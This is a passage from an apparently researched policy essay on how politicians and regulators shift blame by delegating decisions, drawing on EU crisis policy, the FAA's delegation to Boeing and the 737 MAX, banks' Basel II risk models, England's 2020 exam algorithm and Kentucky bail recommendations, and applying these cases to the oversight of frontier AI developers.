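None of these histories shows how much blame politicians would have received without the agency. Comparing newspaper criticism before and after a change gets closer to an answer. *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects* (Mortensen, 2013) does this with more than 1,200 articles about health care in Norway, where the central government took over the public hospitals in 2002 and organized them as enterprises with some autonomy. Newspapers attributed less blame for health-care problems to the central authorities after the reform than before, even though the central government now owned the hospitals. The drop was substantial but delayed. Journalists may take a while to get used to a new arrangement. If so, a minister who hands over a decision shortly before something goes wrong won't get much protection.

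In *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023) asked whether it matters what kind of body receives the decision. They studied two contested European Union policies, the rescue of heavily indebted euro countries and the control of the Mediterranean border. In each case, governments first relied on one kind of body and later on another.

From May 2010, eurozone rescue money came through funds that the member governments controlled. In July 2012 the European Central Bank, which they don't control, promised to do whatever was needed to save the euro and became central to the rescue. At the EU's border, governments first relied on Frontex, an EU agency. From 2017 they relied increasingly on the Libyan coast guard, which the EU paid, equipped and trained.

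Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues searched coverage from the twelve months after each change in seven newspapers (two each from Germany, France and Austria, and the Guardian). They coded every statement in which somebody publicly held a named government or body responsible for the policy. The speaker could be a minister, an opposition politician, an expert or a journalist. They found 424 such statements in 348 articles.

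| Policy and main body in charge | Statements | Aimed at member governments | Aimed at the bodies in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues, funds controlled by governments | 112 | 69 (62%) | European Central Bank 9 (8%) |
| Rescues, European Central Bank | 89 | 30 (34%) | European Central Bank 38 (43%) |
| Border, Frontex | 164 | 63 (38%) | Frontex 99 (60%), Libya 2 (1%) |
| Border, Libyan coast guard | 59 | 18 (31%) | Frontex 23 (39%), Libya 18 (31%) |

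When the independent central bank took a larger part in the rescues, the amount of blame hardly changed, but the governments' share fell from 62 to 34 per cent. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues call this blame shifting. When the Libyan coast guard took over at the border, the governments' share stayed roughly the same, but the total fell by almost two-thirds. They call this blame obfuscation. Newspapers went on reporting that migrants were suffering, but treated it less as Europe's doing. (The paper elsewhere gives the number of border statements aimed at governments as 47 and then 15, instead of 63 and 18. Either way, it fell by about 70 per cent.)

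Both crises were also becoming less severe, which could have reduced blame regardless of who was in charge. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that this should have affected both policies in the same way, whereas total blame fell a lot for one and not significantly for the other. That partly answers the objection, but the two crises may have faded from the news at different speeds. The drop in the governments' share of blame for the rescues is harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason why a fading crisis would shift criticism from governments to a bank.

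However, the count includes ministers' own statements. Many of the statements criticizing the central bank came from member governments, including one from Germany's finance minister. The governments' share of the blame could therefore fall partly because they were blaming the bank more, even if nobody believed them. Opposition politicians also criticized the bank, which is better evidence that the blame actually shifted, because they would normally prefer to attack the government.

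### Applying the newspaper results to developers

AI developers are both independent of government and outside it, so the two effects might combine. There would then be less blame overall, and governments would receive a smaller share of it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it, since the central bank is a public institution and the Libyan coast guard depended on European support.

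A developer would probably shield governments from blame less than the European Central Bank does. Independence protects governments because, once a policy becomes controversial, people learn who was in charge and critics can't plausibly blame anyone else. The central bank's independence is written into the EU's treaties, which no single government can change, whereas a developer makes most of its own release decisions now, but a legislature could take them over.

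The central bank does resemble a developer in one way, because governments never formally gave it the job of saving the euro. It announced what it would do and they let it, which is much closer to letting a decision pass to someone else by default than to delegating it. The fall in their share of the blame therefore suggests that politicians can benefit from leaving a decision to somebody else without any formal act. The experiments on blame didn't test this. However, this is only one case, and the bank's rescue plan was controversial but not catastrophic.

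Blame obfuscation is less likely to carry over to AI labs. It happens because reporters and opposition parties pay less attention to private companies and foreign bodies than to their own government. This may be true of a coast guard in Libya, but the press follows the leading AI developers closely. The people suffering off the Libyan coast also weren't voters in Germany, France or Austria. If a model helped somebody shut down German hospitals, German newspapers would hardly treat it as a foreign problem. Once the press started assigning blame, governments could get a fair amount of it, judging by the border figures, where they still drew 31 per cent after the Libyan coast guard took over.

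Obfuscation is more plausible for smaller or slower harms. If a model made fraud slightly easier every month, there might never be a single event that led reporters to ask who had approved it.

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't delegate to independent or outside bodies unless they also create some other way to hold people accountable. Such measures work only if people use them. Dutch law requires regular evaluations of independent agencies, but only about one agency in seven is evaluated as often as required, and members of parliament seldom use the reports in debates.

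### When blame stays away from ministers

Blame seems to depend more on what people can see of a decision than on the legal arrangement behind it. Politicians made the rules that crippled the Child Support Agency, but the press and the opposition mostly blamed its troubles on bad administration, because the agency sent out the wrong bills. LSE's *How European integration affects blame games in national politics* (2020) likewise argues that EU bodies attract blame when they carry out a policy themselves. When national governments carry it out, they have to work to shift the blame onto the EU. *Shifting the blame or defending the implementation* finds that this isn't always the most credible approach, because people often hold the national government primarily responsible.

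An opposition also needs to be able to attack without embarrassing itself. In Hinterleitner's account, the Conservatives were slow to criticize the government over the Child Support Agency, partly because they had passed the law that created it. The Liberal Democrats wanted to abolish the agency from early on, so the government's critics couldn't agree on an alternative. After an AI disaster, parties that had all left decisions about frontier models to developers while in office would have the same difficulty, though a party that had campaigned unsuccessfully for a public regulator would not.

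Ministers also escaped blame because several people ran the responsible ministry during the dispute. Each departing minister dropped out of the argument, and each new one could ask for time to study the problem. By convention, British ministers resign only over personal wrongdoing, and nobody could claim that a minister had personally miscalculated a family's payments. A minister responsible for AI could easily have left the post before a model released during their tenure caused serious harm.

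However, only a small part of the public ever dealt with the Child Support Agency. Most people knew about it from the newspapers, and the families it failed had little political influence. The Fed and NHS England, whose decisions affect nearly everyone, gave politicians less protection. Voters still punish politicians for a recession, and Starmer evidently expected voters to judge him on waiting lists. If this explains the difference, agencies protect ministers best when the harm falls on a few people whom most voters never meet. A frontier AI disaster that killed thousands would not fit that description, and a minister who had counted on the developer to take the blame could still be blamed.

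## Safety judgments left to the regulated firm

Unlike the Child Support Agency and the Federal Reserve, an AI developer has a product to sell, and it earns money sooner if it decides that its new model is safe. Aircraft manufacturers and large banks have had a similar conflict of interest for decades, because regulators let them make some of the judgments on which their own approval depends.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

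In the United States, a new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows a factory to build it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has delegated some of its work on all three to Boeing, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress.

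The FAA gives a company this authority through an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. The company sets up a unit of its own employees to carry out FAA tasks. For a new design, the FAA decides which tasks to give the unit. It is supposed to delegate the familiar ones and keep the new and safety-critical ones. An engineer in the unit checks whether part of the design meets the rules. The FAA reviews the riskier parts of that work and issues the type certificate itself.

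The engineers stay on the company's payroll, but they legally represent the head of the FAA while they do this work. The FAA can withdraw their authority at any time and for any reason. The FAA, not the engineers, sets the standard for how safe an aircraft has to be.

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the current scheme, traces the use of private inspectors back to at least 1927. The agency said it was expanding delegation because certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years, faster than its resources, and manufacturers had the relevant experience. It also said that delegation would save time and money, and that it had found delegates' approvals to be as good as its own. It denied that the scheme introduced "any type of self-certification".

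Industry wanted the change too. According to Elias, an FAA advisory committee that had sought the industry's views recommended it in 1998. When the FAA asked for public comments, 11 of the 36 commenters generally supported the rule, including Gulfstream and two manufacturers' associations. Fourteen opposed it, including United Airlines and two aviation unions. Some commenters thought the FAA should hire more inspectors instead.

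### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

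The main congressional account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international review team found that the FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that to Boeing too. Boeing's unit was therefore checking the kind of new, critical feature that the FAA was meant to check itself.

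Boeing also made MCAS look less new than it was. In June 2013 its staff planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 one representative asked within Boeing whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing didn't properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative didn't report them to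 the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of this was within the rules, since the FAA had not required its representatives to pass on everything they learned. Their position also made it hard to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Before 2005, company engineers with delegated authority regularly dealt with a contact at the FAA. Under the new scheme, they went through Boeing's managers instead, partly because the FAA wanted its experts to receive fewer inquiries. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for about 1,500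 representatives.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA could have refused the aircraft, but it didn't have the information that would have given it a reason to.

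### How Boeing and the FAA shared the blame

The House committee's staff accused Boeing of faulty engineering assumptions and of concealing information, and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, also criticized both, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced tests during the aircraft's recertification and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

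The FAA therefore kept much of the blame, as one would expect when the law still made it responsible for the result. Boeing faced more tangible consequences. Its board removed the chief executive in December 2019, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Few, if any, FAA officials appear to have lost their jobs over the certification. The transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, stayed in office until January 2021, when she resigned over the attack on the Capitol.

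Congress avoided blame most successfully, although Elias notes that it had generally supported more delegation. In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, it passed a law requiring the FAA to streamline certification, in part by making full use of its power to delegate. The House committee's staff later sorted their findings into six groups, all about Boeing or the FAA. This fits the prediction that politicians will blame whoever had the power to decide and lose little themselves. But the 2018 provisions were a small part of a large aviation law, and few voters are likely to have known about them.

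There is no documented evidence that the FAA or Congress delegated safety judgments to escape blame. The FAA had few engineers for its workload, which explains much of the delegation, and industry pressure probably explains some of the rest. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. An official who mainly feared blame would be unlikely to do that, because the experts' written objections are the first thing investigators would ask for after a crash.

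Officials may not have been very worried about a disaster, either. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the House committee concluded that this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. An official who thinks a crash is very unlikely has little reason to arrange for someone else to take the blame.

Manufacturers complained about slow certification, and Congress wanted the FAA to speed it up. An FAA manager could reduce that criticism every month by delegating more, while the risk of a crash must have seemed remote. The wish to avoid blame for delay could plausibly have contributed to delegation, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary pressure to work faster.

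### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept the system of delegation, but the FAA may no longer delegate the certification of new or unusual design features in critical components, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

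Several other changes addressed the failures at Boeing. Elias describes a duty to disclose safety-critical design information to the FAA, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must approve every member of a company's unit and assign advisers who can talk to the members directly. The law now bars supervisors from harassing or threatening unit members. Congress also authorized $27 million a year for three years to hire and keep technical experts, and repealed the streamlining provisions it had passed in 2018.

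Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, which is how MCAS entered service.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. The MAX decision fits the prediction that officials step in when doing nothing becomes embarrassing, but the 787 decision counts against it, since the FAA acted on technical evidence without waiting for a fatal accident.

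The FAA has since returned this power in stages. An accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, probably slowed the process. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* reports that the FAA then capped production of the MAX at 38 a month. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks.

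In July 2026, the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all aircraft of both types. Over eight months, the agency had found comparable production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. That is better evidence than regulators usually have about delegation, although Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong incentive to be careful. The change is crucial to Boeing's plans to build and deliver more aircraft (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026).

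The FAA could have kept issuing the certificates itself, so it seems to have declined a decision that was within its power. But it said its inspectors could do more good by looking for problems earlier in production, and it publicly expressed confidence in Boeing. That statement will make it harder to avoid blame if a badly built aircraft crashes. The restored power is also narrower than it may sound. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft matches an approved design and is safe to fly, whereas the MAX crashed because of its design.

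### How large banks estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators want them to, because they can earn more for shareholders by lending borrowed money. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, agreed that banks should hold capital equal to 8 per cent of an ordinary company loan, however risky the company was. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky loans, which paid more interest and needed no more capital.

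The committee's second agreement, Basel II, came in 2004. It let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, if a supervisor approved the model. In practice this mostly meant large banks. The supervisors still wrote the formula that turned these estimates into a capital requirement. In simplified form, the capital required for each euro of a company loan is

K = L × (D − P) × m

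P is the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. D is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. The formula calculates D from P. L is the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default, and m adjusts for the length of the loan.

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaulted. If it estimates that 1.5 per cent of the borrowers will default in a normal year, the formula gives a figure of 16.9 per cent for the terrible year. The bank then needs 0.45 × (0.169 − 0.015) × 1.22 × €100 million, or about €8.4 million. If it lowers its estimate to 0.5 per cent, the terrible-year figure falls to 9.8 per cent and it needs only €5.6 million. The loans are exactly the same, but the bank holds a third less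 capital against them. (These figures leave out a 6 per cent surcharge that applied to all such loans.)

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany to see whether banks took advantage of this. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the study, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. The gap in the example is at the top of that range.

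The financial crisis began soon after German banks adopted the models, so even honest estimates might have been too low in those years. But the banks introduced their models gradually, which let the researchers compare loans under the two systems. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks reported them as less risky. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans. Their loan officers seem to have understood the risk well, even if the figures the banks sent to supervisors did not reflect it.

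This is in one respect more troubling than the MAX case, where investigators could point to particular meetings and messages at Boeing. At the banks, many small choices about data and methods could each look reasonable and still add up to an estimate that suited the bank. In a summary of their research, Behn and colleagues also concluded that credit risk across the banks had risen, although the reform was meant to reduce it.

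The official reason for Basel II was to tie banks' capital requirements to risk, and the 1988 rule did this badly enough to make that reason convincing. Banks also knew far more about their borrowers than supervisors did, and no supervisor could have assessed millions of loans. Large banks wanted to use their own models and gained from doing so at the expense of smaller banks, so industry pressure is plausibly part of the explanation too.

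Here too, there is no documented evidence that supervisors wanted to avoid blame. They started with large banks, which had the most data and the most statisticians, and that is enough to explain the choice. A supervisor who wanted someone else to blame might have made the same choice, because voters would be angriest if a large bank failed. Supervisors also had to approve each model, which left written evidence of their own part in the decision.

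The next set of rules, Basel III, limited the models without abolishing them. It added a minimum ratio of capital to a bank's total lending and other exposures, which doesn't depend on the models. In 2017 the Basel Committee set a lower limit on the default probabilities banks could use. It also stopped them from using models for shares, or from estimating their own losses after a large company defaults. Finally, it agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give. The European Union began phasing this in during 2025.

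The floor would make fairly little difference in the example. If the standard rules required €8 million for these loans, and the bank had no others, the floor would be €5.8 million. The bank that reported a default rate of 0.5 per cent would have to hold about €0.2 million more, but this would still be far less than the €8.4 million that an honest estimate would require. A floor like this mainly stops the most extreme estimates. Behn and colleagues would go further and adopt simpler, more transparent rules, because each added layer of complexity gives banks something new to optimize.

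### How AI developers differ

Boeing and the banks judged whether they met standards that others had set. Frontier developers have mostly both set the standards and judged whether they met them, although some governments have begun to write developers' safety frameworks into law. The table compares the three cases.

| | Aircraft manufacturers | Large banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
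| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The FAA | Supervisors, through the capital formula | Mostly the developer |
| What the firm judges | Whether parts of a design meet the rules | How likely borrowers are to default | What its model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Who can refuse | The FAA, which must certify every design | Supervisors, who must approve the models | In the United States, no law requires an agency's approval before release |
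| Evidence from past failures | Decades of accident records | Large numbers of defaults every year | Few serious incidents and no reliable rate |
| Whom the firm's assessors represent | The FAA, in law | The bank | The developer |

Aviation also has a much more mature safety science than AI. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how often a sensor fails, and they can test a part until it breaks. The MAX crashed because software, a bad sensor reading and surprised pilots interacted in a way that Boeing's assumptions didn't cover, which is a newer kind of problem. Most safety problems in frontier AI are of this kind. A government that followed the FAA's principle of delegating only what is familiar would probably leave developers with fairly routine tests and keep every judgment about a new dangerous capability for itself.

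Regulators can catch a firm that understates its risks when accident rates are known. If a bank predicts that 0.5 per cent of its thousands of loans will default and 1.5 per cent do, the error is obvious within a few years. Suppose instead that an AI developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000, when the true risk is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent at the developer's figure and 90 per cent at the true one, so ten such years would give the public almost no evidence about which figure is right. Near misses and smaller incidents could help, but only if developers report them.

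An existing regulator can also take back a decision it has delegated. When the FAA stopped trusting Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates, it had inspectors who could issue them instead. A government that has never assessed a frontier model can't take over nearly as easily, whatever legal powers it has. It may have to choose between accepting the developer's judgment and stopping the model altogether.

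Developers face commercial pressures similar to those on Boeing, which kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the MAX's schedule. But when an aircraft manufacturer cuts corners, its customers' passengers can die, and the MAX crashes cost Boeing a great deal of money. If the risk of such losses didn't make Boeing careful enough, a developer may need even closer supervision, because the people its model harms may never have bought anything from it. Banks are more like developers in this way, because depositors and taxpayers can end up paying for a bank's mistakes.

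The two cases also suggest that a government can be blamed for supervising badly. Investigators could ask the FAA why it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks, because the FAA had a legal duty to certify the aircraft and kept records of how it did so. If a government has no such duty, investigators have less to examine. That may partly protect ministers from blame after a first AI disaster, and so give them a reason not to create a regulator. But voters are used to somebody checking aircraft and banks, and they may be angrier to discover that nobody was responsible for checking the model.

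## Public decisions handed to automated systems

Governments have also handed decisions to statistical models and other software. Unlike Boeing or a bank, these systems have no profits to protect, but a committee can't question them.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, ministers across the UK closed schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer's exams. Students still needed grades, especially for A-levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, calculated these grades with an algorithm.

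Schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked their students in each subject. The algorithm combined these with past results, including those of earlier students at the same school. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could therefore get a lower grade because earlier students had done badly. The algorithm relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, which favoured private schools. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that the algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade.

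Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained part of the problem to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), using the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. The algorithm was meant to reproduce this, so it had to give Bs to about 200 students who had not sat an exam, even though all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students. The grades could be about right for the country as a whole and still seem unfair to many people.

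The committee also asked who had made each decision. The table summarises Taylor's answers.

| Decision | Who made it | Ofqual's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel exams and calculate grades | Gavin Williamson, the education secretary | Advised holding exams with social distancing, or delaying them |
| Design the algorithm | Ofqual, working closely with the education department and the exam boards | Tested 11 or 12 versions |
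| Allow appeals based on mock exams | Williamson | Advised that this might not produce valid grades |
| Use teachers' grades instead | Ofqual, after a weekend of talks with Williamson | Saw no other orderly way out |

Taylor had an obvious interest in this version of events. But Williamson had issued a formal direction on 31 March telling Ofqual to decide how to calculate the grades, and his department had said the grades should follow a similar pattern to previous years. Ofqual could refuse a direction only if following it would directly contradict Ofqual's legal duties, one of which was to maintain public confidence in grades. Taylor said that, in hindsight, the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the system.

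### Blaming a "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August 2020, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. He had earlier called the grades "robust" and "dependable". Williamson said Ofqual had assured him that the formula was fair. According to ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on 'mutant algorithm'* (2020), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before, and Johnson was removing Jonathan Slater, the education department's top civil servant, months before his term was due to end. The official reason for Slater's removal was that the department needed fresh leadership. Johnson gave Williamson his full support.

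Blaming the algorithm worked for about a week at most. Labour rejected the explanation immediately, pointing out that ministers had set out how they wanted the algorithm to work. On 2 September, Taylor told the committee which decisions Williamson had made. But Williamson stayed in office until September 2021, so losing the argument may have done him little harm.

This fits the prediction that officials will blame whoever made the decision and suffer less than if they had made it themselves. However, Williamson got more cover from Ofqual than from the algorithm. Ofqual had a chief regulator who could resign and a chair who could, and did, apologise. The experiments on blame also suggested that people would rather share blame with a person or an organisation than with a machine. Nobody can know whether Williamson would have lost his job if he had set the grades himself, and the prime minister's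 support probably protected him more than blaming Ofqual or the algorithm did.

The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, criticised the regulator most harshly. In a letter quoted in The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm*, he wrote that Ofqual knew the algorithm would cause problems for high achievers at historically weak schools, failed to find a solution and went ahead anyway. The committee had seen less evidence about the minister, and was still waiting for papers on the decision to scrap exams, according to FE Week's *Ofqual’s independence questioned as regulator buried its head in the sand*. An official can escape some blame because an inquiry has better records of what someone else did.

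In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation was gentler, declining to judge how well any exam regulator had performed. It found that the teams had acted with integrity, but that hardly anyone had reviewed individual students' grades before results day. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used somewhat different models, and all four had to go back to the grades that schools had submitted, so a single bad design decision at Ofqual is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

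The statistics regulator also recommended that the roles of a model's commissioner, typically a minister, and its developer always be clear. They weren't clear in 2020. Two days after the A-level results, Ofqual published appeal rules that it had agreed with Williamson's office. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took the rules down. A few days later, his department implied that Ofqual had decided to switch to teachers' grades and that the department had merely agreed.

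Williamson's account changed over time. In October 2025 he told the national Covid inquiry that there had been too much "groupthink" about using a standardised system, and that people hadn't understood how much unfairness it would produce. But according to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Jon Coles, the head of England's largest group of academy schools, told the inquiry that he had warned Williamson of serious unfairness, and that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson said he didn't remember this. The inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate* (2026), in November 2026 but doesn't yet seem to have reported on schools, so any finding against Williamson will come more than five years after he left the job.

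### Was the algorithm chosen to avoid blame?

There is little sign that Williamson chose an algorithm to escape blame. The department had an ordinary reason to want one, because teachers' grades differed a lot from some schools' past results, and using them unadjusted could have been unfair to students in other years. Ofqual also argued that adjusting the grades reduced private schools' advantage.

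If Williamson, the education secretary, had mainly feared angry parents, he would have done better to accept the teachers' grades from the beginning. Far fewer students would have complained, and those who did could have blamed their teachers. He also kept intervening after he had handed over the system's design, which made it harder to say that the regulator had decided. He went against Ofqual's advice by announcing a new kind of appeal, and then objected to the rules Ofqual wrote for it.

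The aftermath is also hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms make attractive scapegoats. When the government cancelled exams again for 2021, Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash. If the algorithm had protected ministers well, they would have had less reason to give it up. But trusting teachers also left the grades to somebody other than the minister, so Williamson may have learned to avoid algorithms without becoming more willing to decide for himself.

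### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Most automated advice never causes a national scandal. Officials get it every day and can ignore it, which makes its effect on their behaviour easier to see. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

After an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to get out of jail. The employee could give the judge a prediction, based on a checklist, of how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

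In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already knew a defendant was low risk learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations matter only for the information they contain, the law should not have changed such a judge's decisions.

It made a large difference. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Some of that increase had another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal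 cases, those just below the high-risk cut-off. (An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), gave 50 per cent for marginal cases, and other researchers have quoted that figure.)

Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a checklist that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

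### Why judges follow recommendations

Albright explains these results with a model in which judges care only about their reputations. In slightly simplified notation, the variables are:

- m, the probability that a defendant released without paying misses court or is arrested again
- M, the blame the judge gets if that happens
- j, the probability that a defendant who is asked for money stays in jail
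- J, the cost to the judge of having someone in jail

The judge asks for money if

mM > jJ

Suppose, as an invented example, that m is 0.1, M is 100, j is 0.5 and J is 16. The judge's expected loss is then 10 from leniency and 8 from asking for money, so the judge asks for money. If a recommendation to be lenient removes 30 per cent of the blame for a mistake, M falls to 70 and the expected loss from leniency falls to 7. The judge then lets the defendant out, even though the defendant is as dangerous as before. In this example, the recommendation changes the decision if it removes more than 20 per cent of the blame.

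The results are consistent with this model, but they don't show what the judges were thinking. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from elsewhere. For example, judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may instead have believed they should do what the legislature wanted. Following the recommendation was also slightly less work, since a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

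Albright suggests that if the recommendation did protect judges, the blame they avoided went to whoever set it, which in Kentucky was the legislature. This is the reverse of politicians using experts to avoid blame. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and it took public responsibility for a rule that would release more of them.

The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but the legislature still had to decide how many of them should have to pay. Before the law, judges had been lenient in 32 per cent of cases. The legislature set the cut-off at 14 points, which meant recommending leniency in about 90 per cent. With the same checklist, a cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched what judges were already doing. Tests of frontier models have the same limitation, since someone still has to choose the score at which a model is too dangerous to release.

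Elections provide a better test of motive, because a judge's fear of blame changes as the vote approaches while the judge's expertise doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the change made little difference to how many defendants misbehaved before trial. Fear of blame is a good explanation, but because the recommendations were to detain, the judges may have been trying to look tough on crime rather than to share blame with an algorithm. Studying whether judges also follow recommendations to release defendants more often as an election approaches could help separate the two motives.

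The evidence from interviews is less clear. In *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, Wenzelburger examined the criminal justice system of Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which uses risk-assessment software called COMPAS. He argues that the software attracts officials partly because it gives them a way to avoid blame for decisions that go wrong. But the officials said they valued COMPAS for information they badly needed, and even the judges didn't mention blame.

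The interviewers hadn't asked directly whether judges use the software to protect themselves, and few judges would volunteer that they do. Still, it is entirely believable that judges use it for the information it provides. One practitioner compared sentencing without the software to throwing darts. According to a practitioner, judges now began by asking whether someone had done a COMPAS assessment, and anyone who hadn't needed a good reason. A tool that officials adopt for its information can become risky to ignore.

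### Asking AI to help govern AI

An exam algorithm or a bail checklist applies rules that people wrote. Current AI systems can also research, draft and argue for such rules. Caputo (2025) writes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that everyone working in AI governance probably already uses chatbots for research and editing. An official who signs a chatbot's draft without understanding it has in effect let the chatbot decide.

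Caputo draws several lessons from American administrative law, which governs what agencies may do with the powers Congress gives them. Agencies know more than Congress about their subjects and may also have different goals, for example because an industry has captured them. Congress and the courts have tried to handle both problems, which could also arise with an AI system.

One safeguard is to limit what can be delegated. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. A legislature that told an AI system to choose a sensible safety threshold for frontier models would leave nearly the whole decision to the system. It could instead ask the system to find the test score that would send at least 99 per cent of dangerous models for a full evaluation. The system would still have a difficult technical problem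 to solve, but the legislature would have decided that missing up to one dangerous model in a hundred was tolerable.

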